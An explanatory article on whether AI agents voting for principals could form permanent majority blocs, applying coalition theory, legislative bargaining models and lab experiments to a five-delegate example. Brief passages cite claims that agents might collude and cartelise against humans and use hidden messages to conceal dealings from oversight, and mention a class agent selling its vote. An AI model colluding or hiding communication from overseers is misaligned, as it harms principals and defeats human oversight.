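# Permanent voting majorities formed by blocs of AI delegates

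## AI delegates, majority votes and coalitions

An AI delegate is an AI agent that votes, or negotiates votes, on behalf of one person or organisation, called its principal. An agent is software, usually running a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps without a human directing each one. AI delegates could serve in any body that decides by majority, such as a parliament, a shareholders' meeting, a residents' association or an online organisation that votes on how to spend its treasury.

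In a body that decides by majority vote, a majority that holds together can take whatever the vote controls. Majorities among people tend to shift, partly because bargaining is slow and promises about future votes are unreliable. AI delegates might bargain with almost no time or effort and reliably keep their agreements, in which case a bare majority of them could form a bloc that wins every later vote. Two older fields bear on whether this could happen. Coalition theory studies which groups form and how they divide what they win, and social choice theory studies how voting rules turn individual preferences into decisions.

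### What counts as an AI delegate

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Andy Hall describes AI delegates as agents that learn a person's values and then either advise on votes or cast them. In the stricter sense, the term covers only agents that cast or trade votes. An agent that only advises leaves the decision, and any deals with other voters, to a human.

*Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, distinguishes AI that mediates between people who are all present from AI that takes part when its human cannot. The second role requires some link between the agent and the person's views. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives a counterexample in Moltbook, a social media platform where every human has an agent that posts, but nothing ties the posts to what the human thinks.

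A delegate also has only one principal. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that under liquid democracy, a system in which voters hand their votes to others who may hand them on again, a single capable agent could accumulate the votes of many users. Such an agent might hold a majority without a coalition, which is a different danger from a bloc of separate delegates.

The closest human precedent is proxy voting, in which a voter gives a representative the right to vote. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models AI in that role and studies how people may choose strategically what to reveal to their own AI. A delegate can therefore follow the preferences it was given faithfully even when they differ from what the voter actually wants.

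### Proposals, and what is in use

The idea predates today's agents. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) described a hypothetical device, perhaps a future phone, that continually votes on its owner's behalf, according to the owner's views, on issues large and small. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, developed this into a model of government. Every citizen has an agent that reflects their opinions, ethical intuitions and preferences about how to allocate resources. Together, the agents form a "democratic swarm" that processes each legislative proposal and votes on it. Citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in.

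Lavi assumes that engineers will fix errors and bias in the models, and concentrates on the remaining problems of populism, privacy and power. Lavi's remedy for populism is a constitution with separate procedures for decisions of different weight. On privacy, Lavi suggests that people now care less about political anonymity and that, with power so widely spread, they may no longer need it. This concession is important because other voters can pay for, or punish, a vote that they can see. Lavi worries most that only people who already hold power could set the system up, and they would have to give that power away. Lavi accepts the label "speculative". In this model the agents only vote and do not bargain with one another.

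In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a narrower proposal, in which personal models vote for their owners in online organisations and ask them when unsure. Much of the burden of noticing when the owner should intervene therefore falls on the model, whereas Lavi leaves it to the owner.

*Scaling Trust* (2026), a research programme thesis by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes agents as "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate and verify agreements for the people behind them. It is about contracts and barely discusses voting. In one example, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee for driving down their street. But an agent that can sell access to a street can use the same tools to sell a vote, and the thesis lists among its open safety questions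 the possibility that agents with cryptographic skills might "collude and cartelise against humans".

Practice lags well behind theory. The closest example in use is JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, an AI system that, according to Hall, is reportedly replacing human advisers in voting the shares in $7 trillion of client assets. The bank has published little about how the system works. Because it votes for many clients, it is closer to a liquid-democracy delegate who holds many people's votes than to a separate delegate for each person. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that company boards use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, none of which is voting.

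Organisations that run on blockchains seem likely to adopt AI delegates first, since their members already vote by software and often fail to vote. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, cite evidence of low participation and concentrated power in the major ones, and describe how Cardano, a large blockchain, lets holders of its currency pass their votes to representatives. Hall reports that NEAR, another blockchain, is building AI delegates. Yet the plan that NEAR's governing body, House of Stake, published for April to December 2026 discusses its delegates at length without mentioning AI ones. The plan also suggests that demand for delegates may be low, since only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens in order to vote had delegated to anyone else.

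The Habermolt platform is open to the public, but its agents only deliberate and do not make binding decisions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports an experiment, also without binding decisions, in which 746 people helped draw up a budget for AI safety. Participants preferred having an agent represent them among other agents to giving their input to a single AI, but they preferred joining the discussion themselves to having an agent do it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a purely theoretical model in which artificial delegates fill in for absent voters when residents decide on a public budget, with results close to those of full turnout. An assembly in which each member's own AI delegate casts binding votes over many sessions and trades votes with other delegates is still only a proposal.

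### Five delegates and 60 units

A small example helps define the terms. Five delegates, A to E, each have one principal and one vote. They meet in regular sessions, and at each session they divide 60 units of something all the principals value, such as money from a common fund. A proposal is a list of five amounts. For example, (20, 20, 20, 0, 0) gives 20 units each to A, B and C and nothing to D and E. Any proposal that gets three votes passes. The delegates can keep making proposals until one passes or the session ends.

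If none passes, everyone receives zero. This is the fallback, meaning what each voter receives if no proposal passes.

A winning coalition is a set of voters large enough to pass a decision under the voting rule. Here, any three delegates (ten possible groups), any four (five groups) or all five form one. Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, because two separate groups of three would need six delegates. Rival majorities therefore always compete for a delegate who could join either.

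The agenda setter is the voter who decides which proposal comes to a vote. Suppose only A has this right, A may propose only once, and every delegate votes purely on what its principal receives. A can then propose (58, 1, 1, 0, 0), which passes by three votes to two because B and C each get 1 unit instead of the zero they would get if it failed. If everyone would instead get 10 units when the proposal failed, A would have to offer B and C at least 11 each, in whole units, and would keep 38. The agenda setter's power therefore depends heavily on how bad the alternative is for everyone else.

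A side payment is something of value that one voter gives another in return for a vote. If the proposal is (30, 30, 0, 0, 0), C has no reason to support it, but A and B can each promise C 5 units afterwards. The result is the same as (25, 25, 10, 0, 0), so side payments add little in this game. They matter more when voters can't divide what they are deciding on, as with a building permit, or when the parties want to hide who gained. AI agents already use them. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, about a simulated legislature in a Stanford class, describes a student's agent that was collecting tokens by selling its vote on every proposal.

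A bloc is a coalition whose members have agreed to vote together across many decisions. Suppose A, B and C agree to support the division (20, 20, 20, 0, 0) at every session and to vote down everything else. After 100 sessions, each of their principals has 2,000 units, and the principals of D and E have none. An equal division would have given each principal 1,200. Majority rule would also have given each principal 1,200 on average if a random three delegates had formed the majority at each session, since each delegate would then win 20 units in about three sessions out of five. Majority rule leaves the principals of D and E with nothing only because the same three delegates win every time.

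### What makes a majority permanent

A voter is on the winning side of a decision if they vote for a proposal that passes or against one that fails. Let $W_t$ be the set of voters on the winning side of decision $t$. A set $M$ containing more than half of the voters is a permanent majority if its members are on the winning side of every decision, that is, if $M \subseteq W_t$ for every $t$. Voters who are never on the winning side are permanent losers.

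The definition is broad. It allows outsiders to win sometimes. If the bloc of A, B and C lets D have its way on matters the bloc does not care about, D is outside the permanent majority but is not a permanent loser. The definition also does not specify how the winners divide the gains. If (58, 1, 1, 0, 0) passed at every session, B and C would win every vote but receive only 1 each. The definition even includes the harmless case in which all five agree about everything and nobody loses. A permanent majority is troubling when there are also permanent losers, or voters who lose almost every time.

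A majority that wins "every decision" must also win future ones, which no voting record can cover. Even a short record can rule out luck, since if all ten groups of three were equally likely to win, the chance of the same group winning ten sessions in a row would be one in a billion. But even a hundred straight wins would not show whether C would change sides at the next session if D and E offered it 25 units. Calling the majority permanent means claiming that something would stop C from accepting, so the claim needs a convincing explanation of what that is.

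The voting record can also mislead observers about why the same voters keep winning. Suppose the five delegates vote repeatedly on whether a town should spend its money on roads or schools. If the principals of A, B and C all prefer roads, their delegates will vote for roads every time without communicating. But if C's principal prefers schools, as D's and E's do, C might still vote for roads because A and B have promised something in return. An observer sees A, B and C beat D and E in both cases, although only in the second have they agreed to vote together.

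One way to tell them apart is to imagine all five voting in secret with no contact beforehand. Roads would still pass if the majority came from a shared opinion, but would fail if it came from a bloc, because C would vote for schools. The difference affects C as well as D and E, because with the bloc in place, roads pass even though three of the five principals would prefer schools.

In Lavi's swarm, agents vote as their owners prefer, so a permanent majority could form only among agents whose owners share opinions. In the division of 60 units, by contrast, each delegate would do best for its principal by getting all 60, so no three delegates start out with the same preferred outcome. A permanent majority there has to rest on an agreement among its members, or on an agenda setter who keeps proposing the same winners.

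### Four abilities inside "perfect coordination"

Majorities among people may shift partly because bargaining is slow and promises are weak. If AI delegates can bargain easily and make reliable promises, the two changes may affect the stability of majorities differently. Easier bargaining helps A, B and C form their bloc, but it helps D and E just as much to make C a better offer. Reliable promises favour whichever agreement came first. The phrase "perfect coordination" obscures this difference because it covers at least four abilities.

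To form a coalition, a delegate has to find partners. ARIA lists finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing them as everyday costs that AI is bringing down, and in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier bases a hopeful picture of society on the same fall in costs. With five delegates the search is easy, since there are only ten possible groups of three. With 101 delegates there are about 2 × 10²⁹ possible groups of 51, too many for any agent to sound out. Delegates in large assemblies would need a shortcut, such as approaching those whose principals have similar interests.

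Computing offers is a separate skill. A has to work out the least that C would accept. That depends on what D and E might offer C, which depends on what A could then offer D.

If A, B and C can communicate privately, they can agree on terms before D and E know there is a deal to outbid. According to ARIA, one of the special capabilities of AI agents is using hidden messages to conceal the nature of their dealings from oversight. Privacy also helps defectors, because C can listen to D without A finding out.

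The last ability is making promises that others can rely on. ARIA calls these "credible commitments", in which an agent verifiably binds itself to a future course of action, often through cryptography or secure hardware. According to the thesis, the necessary cryptography is not yet practical for many uses, while secure hardware is practical but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes early work by Samuele Marro and colleagues on negotiation and contract enforcement between language-model agents that do not trust each other. The programme's public testing ground is not due to open until early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* timetable.

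AI delegates may well gain the ability to bargain well and the ability to commit to deals at different times, and the order could determine whether majorities last. Delegates that could find partners and evaluate offers within seconds, but could not commit to a deal, might change majorities faster than any human parliament. If they instead bargained poorly but always kept their promises, whichever majority they happened to form first might become permanent.

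## Why a winning bloc stays just above half

The members of whichever majority forms first have a reason to keep it small. If A, B and C divide the 60 units equally among themselves, each of their principals gets 20. If they admit D on equal terms, each gets 15, and if they admit E as well, each gets 12. The extra votes don't help the bloc, because three votes are already enough to pass any proposal.

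The political scientist William Riker built a general theory on this arithmetic in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Its central claim, the size principle, is about minimum winning coalitions, which are winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. With five delegates, any group of exactly three is a minimum winning coalition.

### The size principle

Riker's principle applies to zero-sum games in which players are rational, have perfect information, and may make side payments. Riker wrote that in such games "only minimum winning coalitions occur" (quoted in Damiani, 2026, *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*).

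In a zero-sum game the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. The division of 60 units is zero-sum if one measures each result against the equal share of 12. A bloc of three then gains a total of 24 units, or 8 per member, while D and E lose 12 each. A bloc of four gains a total of only 12, because it has only one loser to take from, and a bloc of five gains nothing. So as the bloc grows, the total gain shrinks and more members share it.

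Side payments make it possible for everyone who stays to profit when someone leaves. With perfect information, the players know each other's previous moves and can tell when they have enough votes.

Riker used "rational" fairly loosely, to describe a politician who wants to win and, given two courses of action, takes the one that brings more money, power or success. He thought that people who behave this way shape how institutions work, even though not everyone does. He found the assumption most convincing for people whose duty is to act for someone else, which is also the job of an AI delegate.

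Suppose A, B, C and D have formed a bloc. Any three of them can expel the fourth and raise their own shares from 15 to 20. The bloc of four is therefore what Riker called "unrealizable", meaning that its members would reject it for a better coalition that was immediately available. A bloc of three is stable at least against expulsions, since it cannot drop anyone and still win.

In *William Harrison Riker*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle contrast Riker's view with that of the economist Anthony Downs. Downs's politicians care only about winning office, so they collect as many votes as they can. Riker's politicians have to give favours or policy concessions in exchange for each vote, so whatever they give an unnecessary supporter is wasted. Delegates who divide a fund are in the same position as Riker's politicians.

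Riker cited oversized coalitions that later shrank as evidence. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party almost disappeared from American politics, and nearly everyone belonged to the Democratic-Republicans, who then broke into factions. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, drove some supporters out and confronted opponents. Riker read this as an effort to cut a worthless coalition of everybody down to a useful size. Damiani criticizes such tests because a defender of the principle can explain any oversized coalition by saying that its leaders were unsure of their numbers.

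### How many spare members a bloc needs

Riker made an exception for uncertainty. The less the leaders know, the larger the coalition they will try to build. His example was a body of 101 members in which two loyal groups of 48 compete for five uncommitted voters. Each group needs three of the five, but neither can tell whether its offers have worked, so each may approach four or five. Damiani notes that Riker never explains why the richer group would not make three better offers instead.

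Unreliable promises give a bloc a clearer reason to add a member beyond the minimum needed to win. Suppose each member fails to vote as pledged 20% of the time, independently of the others. Outsiders always vote against the bloc, and everyone gets zero if its proposal fails. A bloc of three needs all its votes and gets them with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so each principal can expect 10.2 units. A bloc of four can lose one vote and still win, so it wins 82% of the time. Each principal can then expect 12.3 units, even though the share in a successful proposal is only 15.

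The table gives the expected units per principal at several failure rates.

| Chance that each pledge fails | Bloc of three | Bloc of four | Bloc of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 14.6 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| 30% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

When pledges fail 30% of the time, the best bloc includes everybody. At 20% it has four members, and at 10% it has three, so the best bloc is smaller when delegates are more reliable. More reliable delegates also make Riker's exception easier to test, because anyone who can measure how often pledges fail can calculate the best bloc size.

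When three votes are needed, a fourth member is worth having only if more than one pledge in nine fails. More generally, let $m$ be the number of votes needed and $q$ the chance that a pledge fails. Adding one spare member multiplies the bloc's chance of winning by $1 + mq$ but cuts each member's share to $m/(m+1)$ of what it was, so the spare is worth having only if $q$ is greater than $1/m^2$.

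In a large assembly of 101 delegates, a bloc of 51 does better than a bloc of 52 only if each member fails to vote as pledged less than once in about 2,600 votes. At a failure rate of 1% the best size is 53, and at 10% it is 62. So even quite dependable delegates would want a few spare members, though 53 is still close to half the assembly.

These figures hold only if members fail independently. Delegates that run on the same model might misread the same proposal in the same way. If members always fail together, a spare member doesn't protect the majority, and the smallest winning bloc is best again, however unreliable its members are.

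A member may also leave because someone pays it to. *Buying supermajorities* (1996) models two vote buyers, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition, and shows that a larger coalition can then be cheaper than a minimum winning one. Suppose an outsider wants five indifferent delegates to pass a proposal, and a rival has 12 units to spend on stopping it. Delegates stay with the first buyer if the offers are equal. If the first buyer pays only three delegates, the rival needs to turn just one, so the first buyer must pay each of them 12, or 36 in total. If it pays four, the rival has to turn two, so 6 each is enough, or 24 in total. If it pays all five, the rival has to turn three, so 4 each is enough, or 20 in total. The extra votes are worth buying only because delegates can go back on the first deal; otherwise, the first buyer would need only three.

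### Can an unwanted member pay to stay?

The political scientist Robert Butterworth objected in 1971 that Riker had ignored what the fourth member of a coalition might do to avoid expulsion. The example, as Damiani tells it in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, is a zero-sum game with five players. A coalition of three wins 30, or 10 each, and the two losers lose 15 each. A coalition of four wins 20, or 5 each, and the one loser loses 20.

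By Riker's argument, three members of the larger coalition should expel the fourth, which would raise their payoffs from 5 to 10 each. Expulsion would take the fourth from 5 to −15, so the fourth offers 6 to each of the others to prevent it. The payoffs within the coalition become (11, 11, 11, −13), and all four members are better off than they would be after the expulsion. The extra money comes from the fifth player, who loses 20 to the coalition of four but would lose only 15 if the fourth were expelled.

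Riker replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* that if three players end up with 33 between them, a coalition of three is worth 33, but the rules set its value at 30. This answer is not very good because the rules also allow side payments, and the fourth player is making one.

Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a better argument in an unpublished 1975 paper. They required that any group inside a coalition receive at least as much as it could win by itself. In Butterworth's coalition, the fourth player and any two of the others receive only 11 + 11 − 13 = 9 between them, but could win 30 as a coalition of three. However the four players share their 20 units, some three of them would gain by leaving.

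McKelvey and Smith's proof assumes that members are free to break away. If four delegates had bound themselves to vote together, three of them could not drop the fourth, even if they would gain by it. Reliable promises reduce the need for spare members but might also stop a bloc from dropping the spares it already has. The proof also does not show that a coalition of three will last. Kenneth Shepsle, who had worked through the same example in 1974, concluded that the bargaining pushes coalitions towards the minimum size but does not keep them there.

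Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, identified the condition that decides the dispute. Minimum winning coalitions are the only ones to expect if the players left outside have no incentive to form a coalition among themselves. Outsiders in Butterworth's game do have that incentive, because a lone loser loses 20 and a pair loses only 15 each. In the division of 60 units they don't, because D and E get zero whether or not they work together. D can't buy a place in the bloc either, because D would have to hand over its whole share of 15 to give A, B and C the 20 units they would each have without D, and would still end up with zero.

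The size principle therefore holds in the running example, though it holds only in a narrow class of games. It would no longer hold if the bloc could also impose charges on outsiders, and could charge one isolated outsider more than it could charge each of two who resisted together. D would then have good reason to pay to join the bloc.

### Votes that are not about dividing a fixed sum

Critics also doubted that real assemblies play games of this kind. In *Hollow Victory*, Hardin (1976) argued that voting in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violates the size principle. More than 20% of House votes were nearly unanimous. David Koehler had collected data and used them to support Riker, but Hardin estimated from the same data that the average winning side was probably near 74%. Hardin concluded that the House does not generally play the restricted kind of zero-sum game that the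 principle requires.

The figures are stronger evidence about what legislatures vote on than about how people divide a prize. Many bills do their opponents little harm, and a member who expects to lose may vote with the majority anyway. The final count also does not show how many of those votes the winners had to give something to get. Hardin also cites a study by Michael Leiserson that found a good fit among the factions of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, where the contest was closer to purely dividing a prize.

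Large coalitions make sense when a decision creates value. Suppose the five delegates are deciding who will take part in a joint project, and three participants would produce 60 units, four would produce 88 and five would produce 120. Equal shares would be 20, 22 and 24 units, so A, B and C gain by letting the others in. If shares are equal, a newcomer is worth admitting when it adds more than the current average share, here 20 units. If D added only 10, the four would get 17.5 each, and the original three would do better without D. McKelvey and Smith's theorem covers this second case, in which each new member adds less than the average.

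Some benefits reach everyone however they vote. If the five principals live behind the same flood wall, A, B and C gain nothing by keeping D and E out of the majority that approves it. But three delegates can vote for the wall and make the other two principals pay for it. Allocating the cost again means dividing a fixed sum. An assembly could pass most of its projects almost unanimously and still have a bare majority that decides who pays.

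### Who gets what inside a bare majority

Riker's principle determines the size of the winning group but not what each member gets. To work that out, we have to specify who makes proposals and what happens if a proposal fails. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models bargaining as a series of proposals and votes. In the simplest version, with five delegates and 60 units to divide, a session runs as follows.

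1. A random draw selects one delegate, with equal chances for all five, to propose a division.
2. All five vote on the proposal at once, without amendments.
3. If at least three vote for it, it takes effect and the session ends.
4. If it fails, there is a new draw, and this continues until a proposal passes.

Suppose the delegates value a unit in a later round as much as a unit now. Before a draw, all five are in the same position and will eventually divide 60 units, so each can expect 12. A delegate should therefore accept an offer of 12 and reject anything lower. If A wins the draw, it needs two more votes, so it should offer 12 each to B and C, keep 36, and give D and E nothing.

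A delegate has a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 36, and a two-in-five chance of being the proposer's partner and getting 12. This averages to 12, the same amount a partner gets.

The proposer keeps more when voters are impatient. If each round of delay reduces the value by a fifth, each partner will accept 9.6 units and the proposer can keep 40.8. In general, the proposer keeps a fraction $1 - \delta(n-1)/(2n)$ of the total, where $n$ is the number of voters and $\delta$ is the value of a unit in the next round relative to a unit now.

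Like Riker's theory, this model produces a majority of three, but not a bloc. The proposer picks partners at random, and at the next session another delegate may propose and pick different ones, so nobody has to lose every time. As Damiani reports, Baron and Ferejohn noted that their majority is not a coalition in the sense of the older theory, because every member acts alone.

The prediction also assumes that each delegate's strategy ignores what happened in earlier rounds. According to the study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), without that restriction five or more sufficiently patient members can sustain any division, including an equal one. For five members, "sufficiently patient" means that $\delta$ lies between 7/8 and 1. The notes treat the need for a complete history of the bargaining as a weakness of these other outcomes. AI delegates could easily keep that history, so 36–12–12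 is a less secure prediction for them than for legislators.

Baron and Ferejohn found that if members may amend a proposal before the vote, the proposer loses power and the majority shares its winnings more evenly. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked their model with amendments in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

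### What people do in the laboratory

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested the model on groups of five students who divided $25 and lost a fifth of it with each round of delay. The model predicted that the proposer would get $17, two partners would get $4 each and the others would get nothing. When amendments were not allowed, the students learned to form bare majorities. The share of proposals that gave two members nothing or almost nothing rose from 11% in the first two of 15 elections to 73% in the last two.

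The students did not learn to divide the money as predicted. Proposers who shut out two members kept only about $10. Voters rejected every offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 or more. Five dollars was an equal share for each of the five members, and students seem to have treated it as the least they should get.

In a second experiment, the researchers extended the series to 25 elections and added a graduate student who followed a computer's instructions and demanded more and more as proposer. All the partners refused in the three elections where this player offered them $4 or $4.50, about what the theory predicts. A split of $15, $5 and $5 passed all three times. No other student proposed it, although it would have earned them considerably more than their usual offers.

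One possible reason is that people find it hard to work out how strong their position is. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, with an experiment in which three people divide a prize by majority vote, so a proposer needs one partner. The weaker potential partner, who can expect less if the proposal fails, should accept a smaller share, but it is not always obvious who that is.

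In their illustration, Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol, and everyone knows the order. Suppose they are dividing 60 units, and if all three proposals fail, Alice gets 10, Bob 20 and Carol 30. Carol ends up with almost nothing, even though she has the best fallback and proposes last. In round three, she would offer Alice 10 for her vote and keep 50. In round two, Bob would therefore also offer Alice 10, because Carol would need 50, and Carol would get nothing. Since Carol would get nothing if Alice's proposal failed, Alice can win her vote in round one with one unit, or in strict theory with none, and keep the rest.

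Agranov and colleagues ran games of one, two and three rounds with students at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where students score higher on mathematics tests. In the one-round game, two players, including the proposer, had a fallback of 5% of the prize and the third had 90%, so the weak partner was easy to spot. In the two-round game, the player with the 90% fallback was the weak one, for the same reason as Carol. In the three-round game, all fallbacks were zero, and in the main version players learned before voting who would propose next. The theory predicts that the first proposer will keep 95% of the prize in the one-round game and all of it in the other two.

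The table covers the later matches, after the students had practiced. A bare-majority offer gives a meaningful share to only one partner. An equal split gives two people, or all three, nearly the same share. The last column shows the share that would have earned a selfish proposer the most, given how the others voted. The three-round figures are for matches in which someone else would propose next.

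| Game | Bare-majority offers | Equal splits | Most profitable share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, one round | 86% | 15% | 76% |
| Caltech, two rounds | 86% | 25% | 69% |
| Caltech, three rounds | 77% | 60% | 53% |
| UCI, one round | 68% | 14% | 73% |
| UCI, two rounds | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| UCI, three rounds | 52% | 83% | 51% |

In the simplest game, nearly all bare-majority offers went to the weak partner, and proposers tried to keep well over half. Students at both UCI and Caltech were willing to exploit a weak partner when they could see who it was. In the two-round game, nearly two-thirds of the bare-majority offers at UCI went to the wrong person, compared with 12% at Caltech. By the third level of complexity, equal splits were the norm at both universities.

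Voters also behaved differently in the three-round game. How unequal an offer was had a clear effect on their votes at both universities, whereas it had no measurable effect in the one-round game. Weak players were also less likely to recognise that they were weak. Voters seem to have relied on fairness in place of a calculation that was too hard.

### Would better reasoners take more?

The comparison between the universities gives some support to the idea that AI delegates, if they reason better than students, would find the weak partners and take nearly everything. In accepted first offers, proposers at Caltech kept 70%, 60% and 50% of the prize in games of one, two and three rounds, and those at UCI kept 61%, 50% and 43%. But the students were not assigned to their universities at random, so they may differ in more than mathematical skill, and both groups moved towards equal splits as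 the game got harder.

The last column of the table is a more serious problem for the inference. A flawless reasoner who joined the three-round game at Caltech should have asked for only 53%, because the other players would have rejected a demand for much more. A proposer can exploit a partner's weak position only if the partner recognizes that it is weak. One very capable delegate among mediocre ones would therefore do best by offering a nearly equal split. The shares the theory predicts become realistic only if all the delegates reason well and expect each other to do so.

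Skill at predicting votes also affects the size of the majority. Agranov and colleagues give an example with five players in which the proposer does not know the minimum each of the others will accept. Any amount from nothing to the whole prize is equally likely, and the proposer expects to get nothing if the offer fails. With a prize of 60 units, offering 20 each to two partners earns the proposer 2.2 units on average. Offering 13.2 each to three partners, only two of whom need to accept, earns 2.5. This is Riker's exception again, except that the uncertainty is about what partners will accept instead of about their promises. Delegates that can predict each other's answers do not need the third partner.

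A delegate can refuse a poor offer even if it calculates that its bargaining position is weak. Its principal could instruct it to refuse anything below 20 units, much as the students refused less than $4. But A needs only two partners, so if just one delegate has this instruction, A will choose two of the others. Refusals can raise A's offers only if at least three of the other four delegates make them.

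## Why any majority can be broken up, and why cheap bargaining does not settle it

Whichever partners A chooses, the delegates left out have a reason to break up the deal. Suppose A, B and C have agreed to take 20 units each but have not yet voted. D, who would get nothing, offers A and B 22 each and plans to keep 16. All three would do better than under the first agreement. C would now get nothing, so C offers D 22 and E 20 and plans to keep 18. This would shut out A and B, who can go back to C with the original offer of 20 each. C accepts, because 20 is more than 18, and the delegates are back at the first agreement.

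| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | Who prefers it to the proposal before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | |
| D's offer | 22 | 22 | 0 | 16 | 0 | A, B and D |
| C's offer | 0 | 0 | 18 | 22 | 20 | C, D and E |
| Original again | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | A, B and C |

This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Marquis de Condorcet published an example in 1785. Nicholas Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) explains that a cycle needs at least three different majorities, and that no voter can belong to all of them. A delegate who did would have to gain at every step and still finish with the amount it started with, which is impossible. Here A, B, C and D are each on the winning side in two of the three rounds, and E is in one.

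### No division is safe

No division would have ended the cycle, because the core of this game is empty. The core is the set of outcomes that no winning coalition can replace with one all its members prefer.

Whenever three delegates have less than 60 units between them, they can vote themselves all 60 and share the difference, so that all three gain. A division in the core would therefore have to give every trio 60 units, and the totals for the ten possible trios would have to add up to 600. But each delegate belongs to six trios, one for each pair that the other four can form, so adding up the ten totals counts every unit six times. The sum is therefore 6 × 60 = 360 for every division, which means that no division is in the core.

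The average trio has only 36 units, so there is always a trio that could gain at least 24 by taking over. The same argument works for any number of voters and any prize. If $k$ of $n$ votes are needed, the average winning coalition holds $k/n$ of the prize, which is less than the whole prize unless the rule requires unanimity.

Faster bargaining would only move the delegates through the cycle more quickly, and whichever three had a deal when the session closed would win.

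Even when the core is empty, A may turn down D's 22 units if it expects C to respond with an offer that leaves A with nothing. If A could count on 20 by staying, switching would give it more on average only if the chance of ending up with nothing were below one in eleven. But A can count on 20 only if B and C turn down similar offers, so whether each member stays depends on what it expects the others to do.

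In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed a way to narrow down the outcomes of games like this one. Here, ten divisions give three delegates 20 units each. None of the ten can directly replace another, because at most two delegates would gain from the change. Under every other division, at least three delegates have less than 20, and those three could move to one of the ten. If all the delegates regard these ten divisions as the only ones likely to last, A should distrust D's offer, because it leaves C, D and E with less than 20 each. This reasoning predicts the size of the majority and how it will share the prize, but not which three delegates will form it.

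### McKelvey's theorem

Assemblies also decide questions other than how to divide money. Suppose the five delegates are deciding how much a town should spend on roads. If each principal has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, the middle favourite beats every other amount in a majority vote. If the delegates must also decide how much to spend on schools, usually no combination of the two amounts beats all the others.

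Each combination of road and school spending can be drawn as a point on a map, with each voter preferring points nearer to a favourite. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows that, unless some point is safe from defeat, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Someone who chooses the order of the votes can therefore steer the assembly almost anywhere, even to an outcome that every voter likes less than some alternative.

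A variant of the running example, in which proposals may leave some units unspent, shows how this can happen. Start from 12 units each.

1. A, B and C vote for (13, 13, 13, 0, 0), which gives each of them one more unit.
2. A, D and E then vote for (14, 0, 0, 1, 1), which again gives each of them one more.
3. B, C and D vote for (0, 1, 1, 2, 0), for the same reason.

After three votes, each with a majority in favour, nobody has more than 2 units and the assembly has thrown away 56.

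McKelvey proved that such chains exist, not that voters will follow them. The delegates reach this absurd result only if each looks just one vote ahead and nobody can propose anything better along the way. After the second vote, any delegate who may make a proposal could offer a majority far more by putting the unspent units back.

In policy disputes, even a voter who fully controls the agenda faces limits. In 1989, Feld, Grofman and Miller measured these limits using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters' favourite policies on either side. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to lead an assembly away from the centre. They concluded that plausible agendas would probably end near the centre.

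### Instability as protection for losers

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, argued that cycles, which many theorists treated as a defect of majority rule, might be an advantage. Pluralist theories of politics held that democracies are steadier when people's loyalties cut across one another, so that opponents over religion may be allies over wages. Social choice theorists looked for patterns of preference that gave majority rule a stable result. Miller noticed that these two ideals were nearly incompatible, because the preferences that pluralists welcomed were essentially the ones that produce cycles. He sided with the pluralists because, if no decision is final, today's losers can hope to win later, even on the same question, and so have a reason to accept defeat and keep taking part.

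The running example shows why losers are attractive partners. If A wants more than 20 units, keeping C is difficult because C already has 20. D and E have nothing and would accept very little, so A could offer them 10 each and keep 40. The worse a majority treats outsiders, the less one of its own members has to offer them to form a new majority. If this led every trio to win equally often, each principal would do as well on average as under an equal division.

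Miller's argument applies only if members are free to leave. If A, B and C have bound themselves to one another, D and E cannot break up the majority, however good their offers. Miller (1992) later proved in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* that preferences cannot produce both a cycle and a permanent majority, but a bloc can still vote as if the cycle did not exist.

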